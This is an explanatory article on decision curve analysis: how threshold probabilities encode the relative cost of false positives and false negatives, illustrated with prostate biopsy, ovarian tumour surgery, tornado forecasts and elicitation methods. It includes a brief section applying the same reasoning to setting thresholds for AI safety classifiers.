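# Decision curve analysis and threshold probabilities: eliciting the relative cost of errors, in medicine and for AI safety classifiers

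## What a threshold probability says about the cost of errors

Decision curve analysis is a method for judging whether acting on a prediction model does more good than harm. It requires data and a judgement of how much worse one kind of mistake is than another, which a clinician can supply by answering a question about everyday practice. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of a urologist deciding which men should have a prostate biopsy. All the men have a high level of prostate specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein measured to screen for prostate cancer, but most have no cancer or a low-grade tumour that needs no treatment. Biopsy is uncomfortable and can cause infection. Finding an aggressive cancer early matters, although most cancers remain curable if the biopsy comes later. Given these considerations,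 the urologist might reply that he would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer.

If ten biopsies find one cancer, nine were unnecessary. Ten is the most the urologist would do to find one cancer, so he treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. He would biopsy a man whose risk of high-grade cancer is at least one in ten, or 10%, but not a man whose risk is lower. This 10% is his threshold probability (pt), the lowest probability of the condition at which a decision-maker would act. His cost ratio is 9 to 1, meaning he considers nine unnecessary interventions as bad as failing to act on one real case. A colleague willing to do up to 20 biopsies per cancer has a threshold of 5% and a cost ratio of 19 to 1.

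### Four outcomes and a few terms

A prediction model uses facts about a person, such as age and PSA level, to estimate the probability that the person has a condition or will develop it. If the doctor acts whenever that probability reaches the threshold, each patient falls into one of four groups. When the doctor acts, a patient with the condition is a true positive and a patient without it is a false positive. When the doctor does not act, a patient with the condition is a false negative and a patient without it is a true negative.

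Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all assessed people who have the condition. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 men with a predicted risk of 10% have the cancer.

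Vickers and colleagues invent a study of 100 men, 25 of them with high-grade cancer, to show why these measures do not settle what a doctor should do. A new blood marker is high in 72 of the men, and 22 of those have the cancer. Its sensitivity is 22 out of 25, or 88%, and its specificity is 25 out of 75, or 33%. Compared with a biopsy for everyone, relying on the marker spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy and misses three cancers. If the urologist considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the three missed cancers weigh as much as 27 unnecessary biopsies. That is slightly more than the 25 avoided, so this urologist does better to biopsy all the men. A doctor with a ratio of 4 to 1 would count the three cancers as 12 unnecessary biopsies and would use the marker. The two options are equally good at a ratio of 25/3, a little over 8 to 1, which corresponds to a threshold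 of about 11%.

### Deriving the threshold

Decision theory links the threshold to the cost ratio. Let p be the probability that a patient has the condition. Each of the four outcomes has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is: U(TP), U(FP), U(FN) and U(TN). The expected utility of each choice is the average utility of its two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Acting: p × U(TP) + (1 − p) × U(FP)

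Not acting: p × U(FN) + (1 − p) × U(TN)

Acting is the better choice when the first sum is larger. Grouping the terms by whether the patient has the condition leaves two differences. B = U(TP) − U(FN) is the benefit of acting when the patient has the condition, and H = U(TN) − U(FP) is the harm of acting when the patient does not. The rule is then to act if p × B > (1 − p) × H. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) state the same rule in terms of profit and loss in *Decision curve analysis revisited*.

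At the threshold the decision-maker is indifferent, so the two sides are equal:

pt × B = (1 − pt) × H

Dividing both sides by B and by (1 − pt) gives

pt/(1 − pt) = H/B, or equivalently pt = H/(H + B).

The left-hand side of the first expression is the odds at the threshold, and the right-hand side is the harm-benefit ratio. The cost ratio is the inverse of the harm-benefit ratio, (1 − pt)/pt. For the urologist, the odds are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9.

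B is the difference in value between acting and not acting on a real case, so it measures both the benefit of finding a cancer and the harm of missing it. No one has to put a value on each outcome separately. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves*, a paper on a related kind of curve, points out that an analysis with four utilities is equivalent to one with the single threshold. The urologist only has to judge how bad a late diagnosis is compared with a biopsy, without expressing it in years of life or money.

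B depends on how effective the treatment is. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of the people who take it a serious side effect, assumed to be as bad as a heart attack. For a patient at 10% risk, the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by one percentage point, which the 1% risk of a side effect cancels out, so the threshold is 10%. A patient who would otherwise have a heart attack has a 10% chance of avoiding it, minus the 1% risk of a side effect, so B is 0.09. A patient who would not have had one bears only the 1% risk, so H is 0.01, and the cost ratio is again 9 to 1. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, B would be 0.19 and the threshold would fall to 5%.

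### Converting thresholds into cost ratios

| Threshold probability (pt) | Most interventions per case found | Cost ratio, (1 − pt)/pt | Harm-benefit ratio, pt/(1 − pt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.111 |
| 5% | 20 | 19 to 1 | 0.053 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 to 1 | 0.0101 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 to 1 | 0.0010 |

Choosing the 50% threshold in the top row makes a strong claim, that a false positive is as bad as a false negative. It is the row people most often adopt without noticing, because 50% looks like a neutral cut-off. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) point out in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* that a man who wanted a 50% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy would be treating an unnecessary biopsy as just as bad as a missed cancer, and they doubt that many men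 would. Small differences in probability matter much more at the bottom of the table. Going from 1% to 2% roughly halves the cost ratio, from 99 to 49, whereas going from 20% to 21% only lowers it from 4 to about 3.8.

A threshold of 10% means that the urologist accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, not one ninth as bad. Someone who worries more about missing the disease will set a low threshold, and someone who worries more about the intervention will set a high one. Published studies express the ratio in both directions, which makes it easier to misread. At a 10% threshold, *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* values a false positive at one ninth of a true positive. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*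 expresses the same tradeoff by counting one false negative as (1 − pt)/pt false positives, which is nine at that threshold.

The phrase "ten biopsies to find one cancer" describes a 10% threshold only if the ten men are alike, each with a 10% risk. A urologist who biopsies every man at 10% risk or above will also biopsy men at 30% and 60%, so he will need far fewer than ten biopsies per cancer across the whole group. If he gives ten as the average for his practice, his true threshold is lower than 10%, because the men at the threshold have less than the average risk. In the 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues avoid this problem by having their imaginary doctor speak of patients in similar health who weigh the risks in the same way.

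### What the derivation assumes

The algebra assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities and pick the option with the higher average. This doesn't describe a patient who also cares how uncertain the 10% estimate is and wants firmer evidence before agreeing to a biopsy. The method also assumes that people act on the thresholds they give. Vickers and colleagues concede that they may not, for instance when an anxious doctor recommends a biopsy despite a low predicted risk.

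The derivation also covers only the choice between acting and not acting. With a third option, one threshold is not enough. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two thresholds for a doctor who can treat, withhold treatment or order a test first. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them.

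The assumption that seems most likely to fail in practice is that B and H are the same for everyone. Rousson and Zumbrunn treat profit and loss as constants, as the standard derivation does. But suppose a model gives its highest probabilities to men with the largest tumours, who also gain most from an early diagnosis. B then rises with predicted risk. The urologist's ratio of nine to one is still right for men near the threshold, where he is indifferent, but it undervalues the cancers found in men far above it.

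*The threshold model revisited*, a later reworking of Pauker and Kassirer's model, finds that the classic threshold does not apply when the definition of the disease already includes the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. An analyst who used it would count that outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the utilities.

### From tornado forecasts to decision curves

The problem of weighing two kinds of error against each other is older than its use in medicine. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into 2,803 forecasts: 28 correctly forecast tornadoes, 72 false alarms, 23 missed tornadoes and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley was right 96.6% of the time. Within two months G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who never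 predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Percentage correct treats a false alarm as being as bad as a missed tornado, which corresponds to the 50% row of the table. A different weighting can change which method scores better. Compared with never forecasting a tornado, Finley's method caught 28 more tornadoes but raised 72 false alarms. It therefore does better if a missed tornado is more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times as bad as a false alarm, which is the case at every threshold below 28%.

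The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce joined the argument that November with a paper in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He proposed an index of forecasting skill and a separate formula for the average profit per prediction, which counts a profit for each true positive and a loss for each false positive. Murphy thinks this formula was quite possibly the first analytical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth. Rousson and Zumbrunn equate it with the benefit that decision curve analysis starts from.

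*Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) shows that Peirce's skill index is identical to the index Youden proposed for diagnostic tests in 1950, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Researchers still use Youden's index to pick cut-offs. This involves a hidden value judgement, because choosing the cut-off that maximises the index amounts to setting the threshold probability equal to the prevalence. In Finley's data, with 51 tornadoes in 2,803 forecasts, that means treating a missed tornado as 54 times as costly as a false alarm, whether or not the forecaster would have agreed.

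Pauker and Kassirer brought the threshold into medicine in 1975. They asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating, and derived the answer from the benefits and harms of treatment, as above. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin reasoned in the opposite direction, taking the threshold as given and inferring from it how a patient weighs a false positive against a false negative. They then calculated a model's net benefit by weighting its false positives by that ratio and subtracting them from its true positives, and plotted the result over a range of thresholds.

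Older methods required data on the harms of biopsy and the consequences of missing a cancer, which studies of prediction models seldom contain. Vickers and Elkin needed only the data used to test the model and a rough idea of which thresholds were reasonable. They tried their method on models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles, the glands beside the prostate.

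### The same two errors in a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a model that scores an AI system's input, output or action for harm, so that an operator can block it, send it to a reviewer or let it through. For example, it might score a question about a toxic chemical, or a command that an AI agent is about to run on someone's computer. The operator can make the same two errors as the urologist. Blocking a chemistry student's harmless question is a false positive, and answering a would-be poisoner is a false negative. If the operator would block at most 99 harmless requests to stop one similar but harmful request, the threshold is 1% and the cost ratio is 99 to 1, provided that the classifier's score is a probability or the operator can turn it into one. Human review adds a third option, much like Pauker and Kassirer's diagnostic test, so the operator needs two thresholds, one for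 sending a request to a reviewer and a higher one for blocking it.

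## Specifying the decision and its outcomes

The urologist's threshold of 10% is for a biopsy. He would give a different number for repeating the blood test or removing the prostate, because an unnecessary blood test does little harm and unnecessary surgery does a great deal. Before giving a threshold, he needs to know what he would be doing, to which patients, and what would happen to them otherwise. *Development and evaluating multimarker models for guiding treatment decisions* makes this the first step in its method, which is to define the treatment, the comparator, the eligible patients and the relevant outcomes.

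### Naming the action and the alternative

*A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* specifies precisely the decision to be made, which is whether a patient being considered for a CT scan of the heart arteries should instead go straight to invasive angiography, where a doctor passes a catheter into those arteries. A false negative does relatively little harm here, because a patient the model misses still has the scan and can have angiography afterwards, so the error causes a delay. If the alternative were to send the patient home, the same error could leave a blocked artery undetected.

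Other studies publish a decision curve without specifying the decision it should inform. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* tests a model that predicts which patients in neurological intensive care will die in hospital. It compares the model with "treat all" and "treat none" but doesn't define the action that should follow a high score. In an external test, nearly 70% of the patients the model classed as high-risk survived to discharge. Closer monitoring would do those survivors little harm, but withdrawing life support could kill them, so no single threshold can suit both actions. The paper calls its threshold descriptive and warns against using it to limit treatment, which leaves it unclear what the decision curve measures.

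*Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) lists failure to specify the clinical decision as the first error. It allows one exception, for general prognostic models that doctors use in counselling. A cancer patient who asks how long she has left may use the answer to decide whether to retire or when to visit her children, and no analyst could list all such decisions in advance. Capogrosso and Vickers (2019), in *A systematic review of the literature demonstrates some errors*, examined 50 articles that used decision curve analysis and found that 81% clearly reported the clinical decision.

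### Four costs for an ovarian tumour

Once the decision is clear, an analyst can put a cost on each of its four outcomes. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) does this for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. If the doctor acts on the result, the woman has surgery at a specialist cancer unit. If the doctor does not act and she has cancer, the diagnosis comes late and a general surgeon or gynaecologist may treat her. The cost of each outcome is the estimated percentage of women with that outcome who die or suffer severe illness.

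| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | True positive: 15. Some women die or fall seriously ill despite early treatment, or because of it | False positive: 5. Surgery can cause complications such as blood clots |
| Do not operate | False negative: 95. Diagnosis is late and treatment may not be specialist | True negative: 0. The ultrasound scan is very safe |

A cost is a utility with its sign reversed, so the formula for the threshold still holds. The harm of an unnecessary operation, H, is 5 − 0 = 5, and the benefit of a needed one, B, is 95 − 15 = 80. The threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%, and the cost ratio is 16 to 1. At this threshold, one woman in 17 has cancer. Operating on all 17 costs 15 for the woman with cancer and 16 × 5 = 80 for the others. The total is 95, the same as for operating on none of them, which confirms the threshold.

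The result depends heavily on the estimate of 95. If only half the women with a missed cancer came to serious harm, B would fall to 35 and the threshold would rise to 12.5%.

### When a scan comes first

Wynants and colleagues observe that a doctor would typically require a higher risk of cancer to operate than to order an MRI scan. To see why, using the four costs, suppose that the scan is harmless, that it detects 90% of cancers and wrongly suggests cancer in 10% of women without it, and that doctors operate only after a positive scan. Scanning a woman with cancer then gains 90% of 80, or 72. Scanning a woman without cancer loses 10% of 5, or 0.5. The threshold for scanning, compared with doing nothing, is 0.5/(0.5 + 72), or about 0.7%, although a missed cancer is as bad as before.

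The scan also changes the threshold for surgery, because the alternative to operating at once is now to scan first. Operating at once gains 8 more for each woman with cancer and loses 4.5 more for each woman without, so it is better only above a risk of 4.5/(4.5 + 8), or 36%. Between 0.7% and 36%, the doctor should scan. The original 6% threshold applies only where no scan is available.

Preventive drugs have low thresholds for the same reason scans do. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, contrast statins, whose harms are relatively small, with major cancer surgery. The threshold can be contentious even for a single kind of treatment. Wynants and colleagues report that American heart associations lowered the usual thresholds for preventing cardiovascular disease in 2013, and a later guideline from the US Preventive Services Task Force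 raised them.

### Whose harm, and whose money

The ovarian cancer table counts only harm to the woman with the tumour, but surgery can also harm other patients. Where waiting lists for specialist care are long, every operation, necessary or not, delays treatment for someone else. If this delay adds 5 to the harm of each operation, the harm of a false positive becomes 10 and that of a true positive 20. The threshold rises to 10/(10 + 75), or about 12%. A surgeon thinking only of the patient might choose 6% and a hospital manager 12%, even if they agree on the medical facts, so whoever asks them for a threshold has to specify whose harms count.

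The same goes for money. Health economists who take a societal perspective include costs such as lost working time, and they need a monetary value for improvements in health to weigh these costs against illness. A doctor asked for a threshold may already have taken the price of surgery into account, in which case an analyst who deducts that price later will count it twice.

Limited capacity is harder to express as a threshold. An intensive care unit with three free beds might admit the three patients at highest risk, so its cut-off is the third patient's risk. That could be 5% on a quiet day and 40% on a busy one, even if nobody's view of the harms has changed. Millard and colleagues distinguish cut-offs set by a fixed budget from those set by the relative importance of the two errors. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models in the presence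 of resource constraints*, calculate how much of a model's net benefit a hospital can still obtain with its available beds. In their example, converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost net benefit, but each false positive then carries a higher penalty. This approach seems better than letting capacity set the threshold, because it keeps a shortage of beds separate from the judgement about harm.

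### Counting a harm twice

The 15 points assigned to a true positive already include the harm that surgery and chemotherapy do to women with cancer. The benefit of 80 is what remains after subtracting them, so the 5 should cover only harm to women without cancer. An analyst who increases the 5 to include surgical harm to women with cancer counts that harm twice. If surgery accounts for 5 of the 15 points, the mistaken threshold is 10/(10 + 80), or 11%, almost double the correct one.

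Mixing two formulas leads to a similar mistake. In H/(H + B), B is the benefit after subtracting the harm of treatment, but trials often report G, the benefit before subtracting it. If treatment harms people with and without the disease equally, G = H + B and the threshold is H/G. The imaginary heart drug in the previous section has a 10% benefit before harm and a 1% risk of a serious side effect, so both formulas give a threshold of 10%. Putting G in place of B in the first formula gives 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

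That error is small because the drug does little harm. *The threshold model revisited* gives an example with a larger error. In a trial, the anticoagulant rivaroxaban cut the share of patients with a new blood clot by 5.8 percentage points, from 7.1% to 1.3%, but raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 points. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, H/G is 83%, whereas the mixed formula gives 45%.

Even the 83% is the wrong threshold for these patients. It applies to the probability that a patient has the disease, but everyone in the trial had already had a clot, and the uncertainty was whether they would have another. G already includes the 7.1% risk of another clot, so a doctor who compared that risk with a threshold of 83% would count it twice and withhold a drug that does slightly more good than harm. The relevant threshold is the risk of another clot above which the drug is justified. Rivaroxaban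 prevents 81.2% of clots, so this threshold is 4.8/81.2, or 5.9%, and the average patient in the trial was just above it. Most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%.

### Why a statistical rule cannot supply the threshold

Researchers often skip these questions and let a computer find the "optimal" cut-off in their data. One common rule is to choose the cut-off that misclassifies the fewest patients, which was 31% in the ADNEX data. The table gives the sensitivity and specificity that Wynants and colleagues report at several thresholds, and the number of errors these rates imply for 1,000 women, of whom 410 have cancer.

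| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | Unnecessary operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 8 | 230 |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 29 | 118 |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 49 | 89 |
| 41% | 83% | 88% | 70 | 71 |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 98 | 59 |

Raising the threshold from 6% to 31% spares about 140 women an unnecessary operation but misses about 41 more cancers. If a missed cancer is 16 times as bad as an unnecessary operation, those cancers are as bad as more than 650 unnecessary operations. The higher threshold is better only for someone who considers a missed cancer less than about 3.5 times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

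Minimising misclassification treats the two errors as equally bad, so for a calibrated model it should give a threshold of 50%, but here it gave 31%. According to the table, 12% of the cancers and 5% of the benign tumours had predicted risks between 31% and 50%. About 60% of the women in that range therefore had cancer, which is why the threshold fell below 50%. Either ADNEX underestimated their risk or the sample happened to contain unusually many cancers in that range. The 31% threshold thus reflects miscalibration or chance as well as the judgement that the two errors are equally bad, which few doctors would accept. Another sample from the same population could give a different threshold.

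### The Youden index

The other popular rule is to maximise the Youden index, which amounts to setting the threshold at the prevalence. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it even for language models that grade the output of other models. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable only when half the people tested have the disease. Youden made the claim without this condition, and *Context-Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* repeats it.

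In the ADNEX figures, finding one more of the 410 cancers raises sensitivity by 1/410, and sparing one more of the 590 other women an operation raises specificity by 1/590. The index adds sensitivity and specificity, so it counts finding one cancer as equal to avoiding 590/410, or about 1.4, unnecessary operations. A threshold of 41%, the prevalence, implies the same weighting, so the index would peak there if the model were calibrated. In the table it is highest at 20% and 31%, so miscalibration or chance has affected this rule too.

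Smits considers a test with the same sensitivity and specificity in two populations. The Youden index weights a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm where 25% of people have the disease, but only a third as heavily where 75% do. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist testing for lung cancer would value a missed case differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men. He still defends the index in some settings. A screening test in a low-prevalence population may only send people to a doctor, which justifies a low threshold, while a positive result in a high-prevalence population may lead to an invasive procedure. The index gives a sensible answer in those settings because prevalence happens to rise with the harm of the action that follows a positive result.

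The Youden index can also rank the wrong model higher. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares a true model with several others. At a threshold of 50%, where the two errors are equally bad, the true model classifies more patients correctly than one of the others (73.7% against 68.9%) but has a lower Youden index (0.248 against 0.358).

Researchers nevertheless use such cut-offs in decision curve analysis, where the threshold is supposed to come from a judgement about harm. *Development and validation of a predictive model for severe radiation-induced esophagitis* takes 13% as the optimal threshold because it maximises the Youden index, and recommends the model for early warnings and closer follow-up. Closer follow-up is a mild intervention, so it might justify a much lower threshold. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators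 for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* centres its thresholds on the prevalence, 67.5%. A threshold of 67.5% implies that a missed case is about half as bad as a false alarm, which is an odd judgement for a screening test.

*Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* takes its "reasonable" range of thresholds from the decision curve itself, using the interval between the points where the model's line crosses those of the default strategies. This is circular, since a model will always look useful across a range chosen for that reason. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* describes a cancer model for which this kind of reasoning would mislead. Doctors typically use a threshold of about 10% for a biopsy, where biopsying everyone would be better than using the model, but the model's curve might tempt researchers to recommend thresholds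 of 25% to 50%.

Data can help to set a threshold if they cover the consequences of both acting and not acting. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* illustrates this by plotting the risk to treated and untreated patients at each level of an imaginary blood marker. The best cut-off is where treatment starts to lower the risk. The ADNEX dataset contains only predictions and diagnoses, so Wynants and colleagues had to take their four costs from elsewhere. Those costs involve a value judgement, because they count a death and a severe complication, such as a bowel obstruction, equally. A woman who considers death far worse, and who thinks a missed cancer is more likely to cause it than surgery is, would want surgery at a risk of cancer below 6%.

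## Asking people for a threshold

Someone has to ask a woman or her doctor at what risk of cancer she would want surgery, because the ADNEX data could not show this. Elicitation means using a defined procedure to obtain a person's judgement as a number, which here is a stated threshold. In some of the five main methods, the respondent weighs all the harms and benefits at once. In others, the respondent judges the errors or outcomes separately and the analyst combines the answers.

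### Asking for a probability or a number of patients

One can ask a urologist directly, "What is the lowest risk of high-grade cancer at which you would recommend a biopsy?" The answer is the threshold probability pt, so 10% needs no conversion. The question is quick, but it depends on the urologist's ability to picture a man at 10% risk and distinguish him from a man at 5%. A doctor who has never used a prediction model may have little practice at this.

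The second method is to ask the urologist for a count: "Among men with the same risk, how many would you biopsy, at most, to find one high-grade cancer?" If the answer is N, the threshold is 1/N, so 15 biopsies give a threshold of 6.7%. Counts make differences between low thresholds easier to notice, since 1% and 2% correspond to 100 and 50 biopsies. The words "with the same risk" keep the urologist from giving the average for their whole practice.

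Analysts can ask a similar question to estimate the harm of a test. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, investigators would do no more than about 30 MRI scans to find one high-grade cancer if the scan were perfect. The harm of a scan is then 1/30, or 0.033, which the analyst subtracts from the net benefit of any model that requires a scan.

Vickers and colleagues give no data on whether a urologist would repeat his answer a month later. They do consider the doctor who has no idea what threshold to give. They argue that if he cannot compare a predicted probability with any threshold, the prediction is of no clinical use to him, and there is nothing for decision curve analysis to evaluate.

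Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, offer a method for a doctor who knows the probability, p, that a patient needs treatment, but not his own threshold. He should treat only if he judges that failing to treat a patient who needs it is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as treating one who does not. In their main example, a healthy 35-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and has about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics are justified only if failing to treat her when she needs it is at least about 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily. Nixon and colleagues suggest considering illness, public health (including antibiotic resistance) and money one at a time, starting with the most important. If all three favour the same choice, the doctor need not combine them.

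This version needs only a yes-or-no answer, which is enough to decide one patient's treatment. But it doesn't produce a threshold for a study, because a yes at 6% shows only that the threshold is 6% or lower.

### A urologist's reasons for 5% to 20%

A study needs a range of thresholds because thresholds differ among doctors and patients. Vickers and colleagues illustrate how a urologist might justify a range of 5% to 20% for prostate biopsy. Most of the urologist's reasons combine a fact with a value judgement.

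| The urologist's reason | Factual part | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| He would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer, so his own threshold is about 10% | None | A late diagnosis is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy |
| More aggressive colleagues might biopsy at 6% or 7% | What his colleagues do | Their cost ratios, roughly 13 to 1 and 16 to 1 |
| No one should have a biopsy below 5%, which is about the prevalence among 70-year-olds, and most of them do not have one | The prevalence and current practice | Current practice is right |
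| About 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and the risk of cancer should be higher than that | The infection rate | An infection is about as bad as a late diagnosis |
| Older patients, or those who dislike medical procedures, might want 15% | What these patients want, and how much older men gain from a diagnosis | The patients' own dislike of biopsy |
| Few patients would refuse above 20%, about the risk at a PSA of 25 ng/mL, which doctors regard as extremely high | The risk at that PSA level, and how patients behave | A risk that doctors call extreme is enough to justify a biopsy |

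A floor based on the infection rate depends on how bad an infection is compared with a late diagnosis, even though the rate looks like the most objective reason for a floor. The urologist has made that value judgement without stating it. Biopsy can infect a man whether or not he has cancer, so the threshold is H/G, the harm of biopsy divided by its benefit before subtracting that harm. If an infection is exactly as bad as a late diagnosis and biopsy does no other harm, the threshold is 4%. It falls to 1% if an infection is a quarter as bad and rises to 8% if an infection is twice as bad.

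His argument from prevalence relies on custom. If biopsy became painless and safe, 5% of 70-year-olds would still have high-grade cancer, but doctors would have much less reason not to biopsy them. The 15% for older men may partly reflect the fact that they have fewer years left in which a missed cancer could harm them. An older man would then benefit less from a biopsy even if he valued his health as much as a younger man does.

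Separating the two parts shows what evidence could change the range. A new study of infections could change the 4%, and a survey of patients could test the 15%. No study of biopsies could show that the urologist's own 10% is wrong. The urologist also leaves out the price of a biopsy, which Vickers and colleagues say another doctor might include.

*Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses a similar argument for thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. These are higher than the usual rate of bleeding after a tonsillectomy, 0.8% to 3.5%, but lower than a risk at which it would be unreasonable not to intervene. The usual bleeding rate is a weak reason for a minimum threshold, because one possible intervention is closer observation, which might be worth providing at a risk of 2%.

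### Rating regret

The third method asks about the two errors separately. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, define regret as the difference in utility between what a doctor did and what, in hindsight, he should have done. They ask him to rate two kinds of regret from 0, for none, to 100, for the most he could feel. For the regret of omission, he imagines having withheld a treatment that the patient turned out to need. For the regret of commission, he imagines having given a treatment that turned out to be unnecessary. The threshold is

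pt = 1/(1 + regret of omission/regret of commission).

A doctor who rates his regret at 60 for an omission and 30 for a commission regrets the omission twice as much, so his threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. Tsalatsanis and colleagues also describe two hypothetical doctors considering a prostate biopsy. One answers 50 and 10, which gives a threshold of about 17%, and the other answers 70 and 60, which gives 46%. For a patient with a 20% risk of cancer, the first doctor would recommend a biopsy and the second would not.

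The formula is the same as H/(H + B), where H is the regret of commission and B is the regret of omission. If someone feels no regret about unnecessary treatment, H is zero, so the threshold is also zero and they would treat everyone. The paper gives 100% for this case, which is backwards.

Rating regret is easier than making a series of choices, but the formula is valid only if a rating of 60 means exactly twice as much regret as 30. Low thresholds are very sensitive to the smaller rating. A doctor who answers 90 and 10 has a threshold of 10%, and changing the 10 to a 5 lowers it to about 5%. With whole numbers, answers of 100 and 1 give the lowest threshold above zero, just under 1%, so the scales are unsuitable for very rare and serious harms.

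Tsalatsanis and colleagues also ask how many mistakes a doctor could tolerate. The first of their doctors would accept missing one of the 20 cancers expected among 100 men with a 20% risk. They infer that he would be comfortable withholding a biopsy only when the risk is below 1/20, or 5%. His threshold is about 17%, so at risks between 5% and 17% he should withhold the biopsy but would feel uneasy about it.

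The 2010 paper is theoretical and states that the method had not been tested in a clinic. *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues, 2011) adapts the method to the decision to refer a dying patient to a hospice. There the patient, or someone acting for the patient, can take the doctor's place in rating the regret.

### Changing a number until the choice changes

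In the threshold technique, an interviewer asks respondents to choose between two options, then changes one number until they switch. For example, the interviewer might first ask a man whether he would have a biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20%. If he says yes, the interviewer lowers the risk to 10%, then to 5%. If he accepts at 10% and refuses at 5%, his threshold is somewhere between them. The analyst can report that interval or take its midpoint, 7.5%.

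The technique can also vary a benefit or a harm. Devereaux and colleagues used it with patients and physicians to study treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. They told respondents that without treatment, the two-year risk was 12% for a stroke and 3% for severe bleeding. They then asked whether respondents would accept warfarin if it raised the bleeding risk to 5% but prevented every stroke. If a respondent accepted, they gradually lowered the drug's stated effectiveness until the respondent refused it.

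Suppose a patient will take warfarin only if it lowers the risk of a stroke by at least four percentage points. To convert this into a threshold, the analyst needs to know what share of strokes the drug prevents. If it prevents two thirds, a reduction of four points requires an untreated risk of 4 ÷ 2/3, or 6%, which is the patient's threshold for taking warfarin.

Respondents only have to make choices, but they may have to keep several probabilities in mind, and the starting point can influence their answers. Percy and Llewellyn-Thomas asked people to choose between resuscitation and a do-not-resuscitate order. For one group, resuscitation was initially certain to lead to survival without brain damage, and the researchers then lowered that chance. For the other group, it was initially certain to lead to brain death, and the researchers then improved the odds. The first group required a higher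 chance of a good outcome to choose resuscitation than the second group did. Simes and Coates also varied the starting point in a study of chemotherapy for breast cancer, but found no significant effect.

Evidence on whether people give the same answers later is also mixed. When Brundage and colleagues repeated their questions about cancer treatment after roughly six weeks, 85% of the thresholds were lower. Duric and colleagues found moderate to good agreement after an average of 17 months.

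### The standard gamble

The standard gamble values each outcome separately. The respondent imagines choosing between living in a certain state of health, such as having had an unnecessary biopsy, and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise causes immediate death. The interviewer varies p until the respondent finds the two options equally good, and that value of p is the utility of the state.

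The interviewer needs utilities for all four outcomes to obtain a threshold for biopsy. Suppose a man without cancer who avoids a biopsy is in full health, with a utility of 1. The respondent's gambles give utilities of 0.999 for an unnecessary biopsy, 0.909 for a cancer found early and 0.900 for one found late. H is then 1 − 0.999 = 0.001 and B is 0.909 − 0.900 = 0.009, so the threshold is 0.001/0.010, or 10%.

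Small changes in the respondent's answers can change the threshold a lot, because H and B are small differences between much larger numbers. If he had given 0.998 for an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold would be 18%. To give a reliable answer, he would need to distinguish between a one-in-1,000 and a two-in-1,000 chance of death, which few people can do. Someone who refuses to accept any risk of death gives every state a utility of 1, so H and B are both zero and the threshold is undefined.

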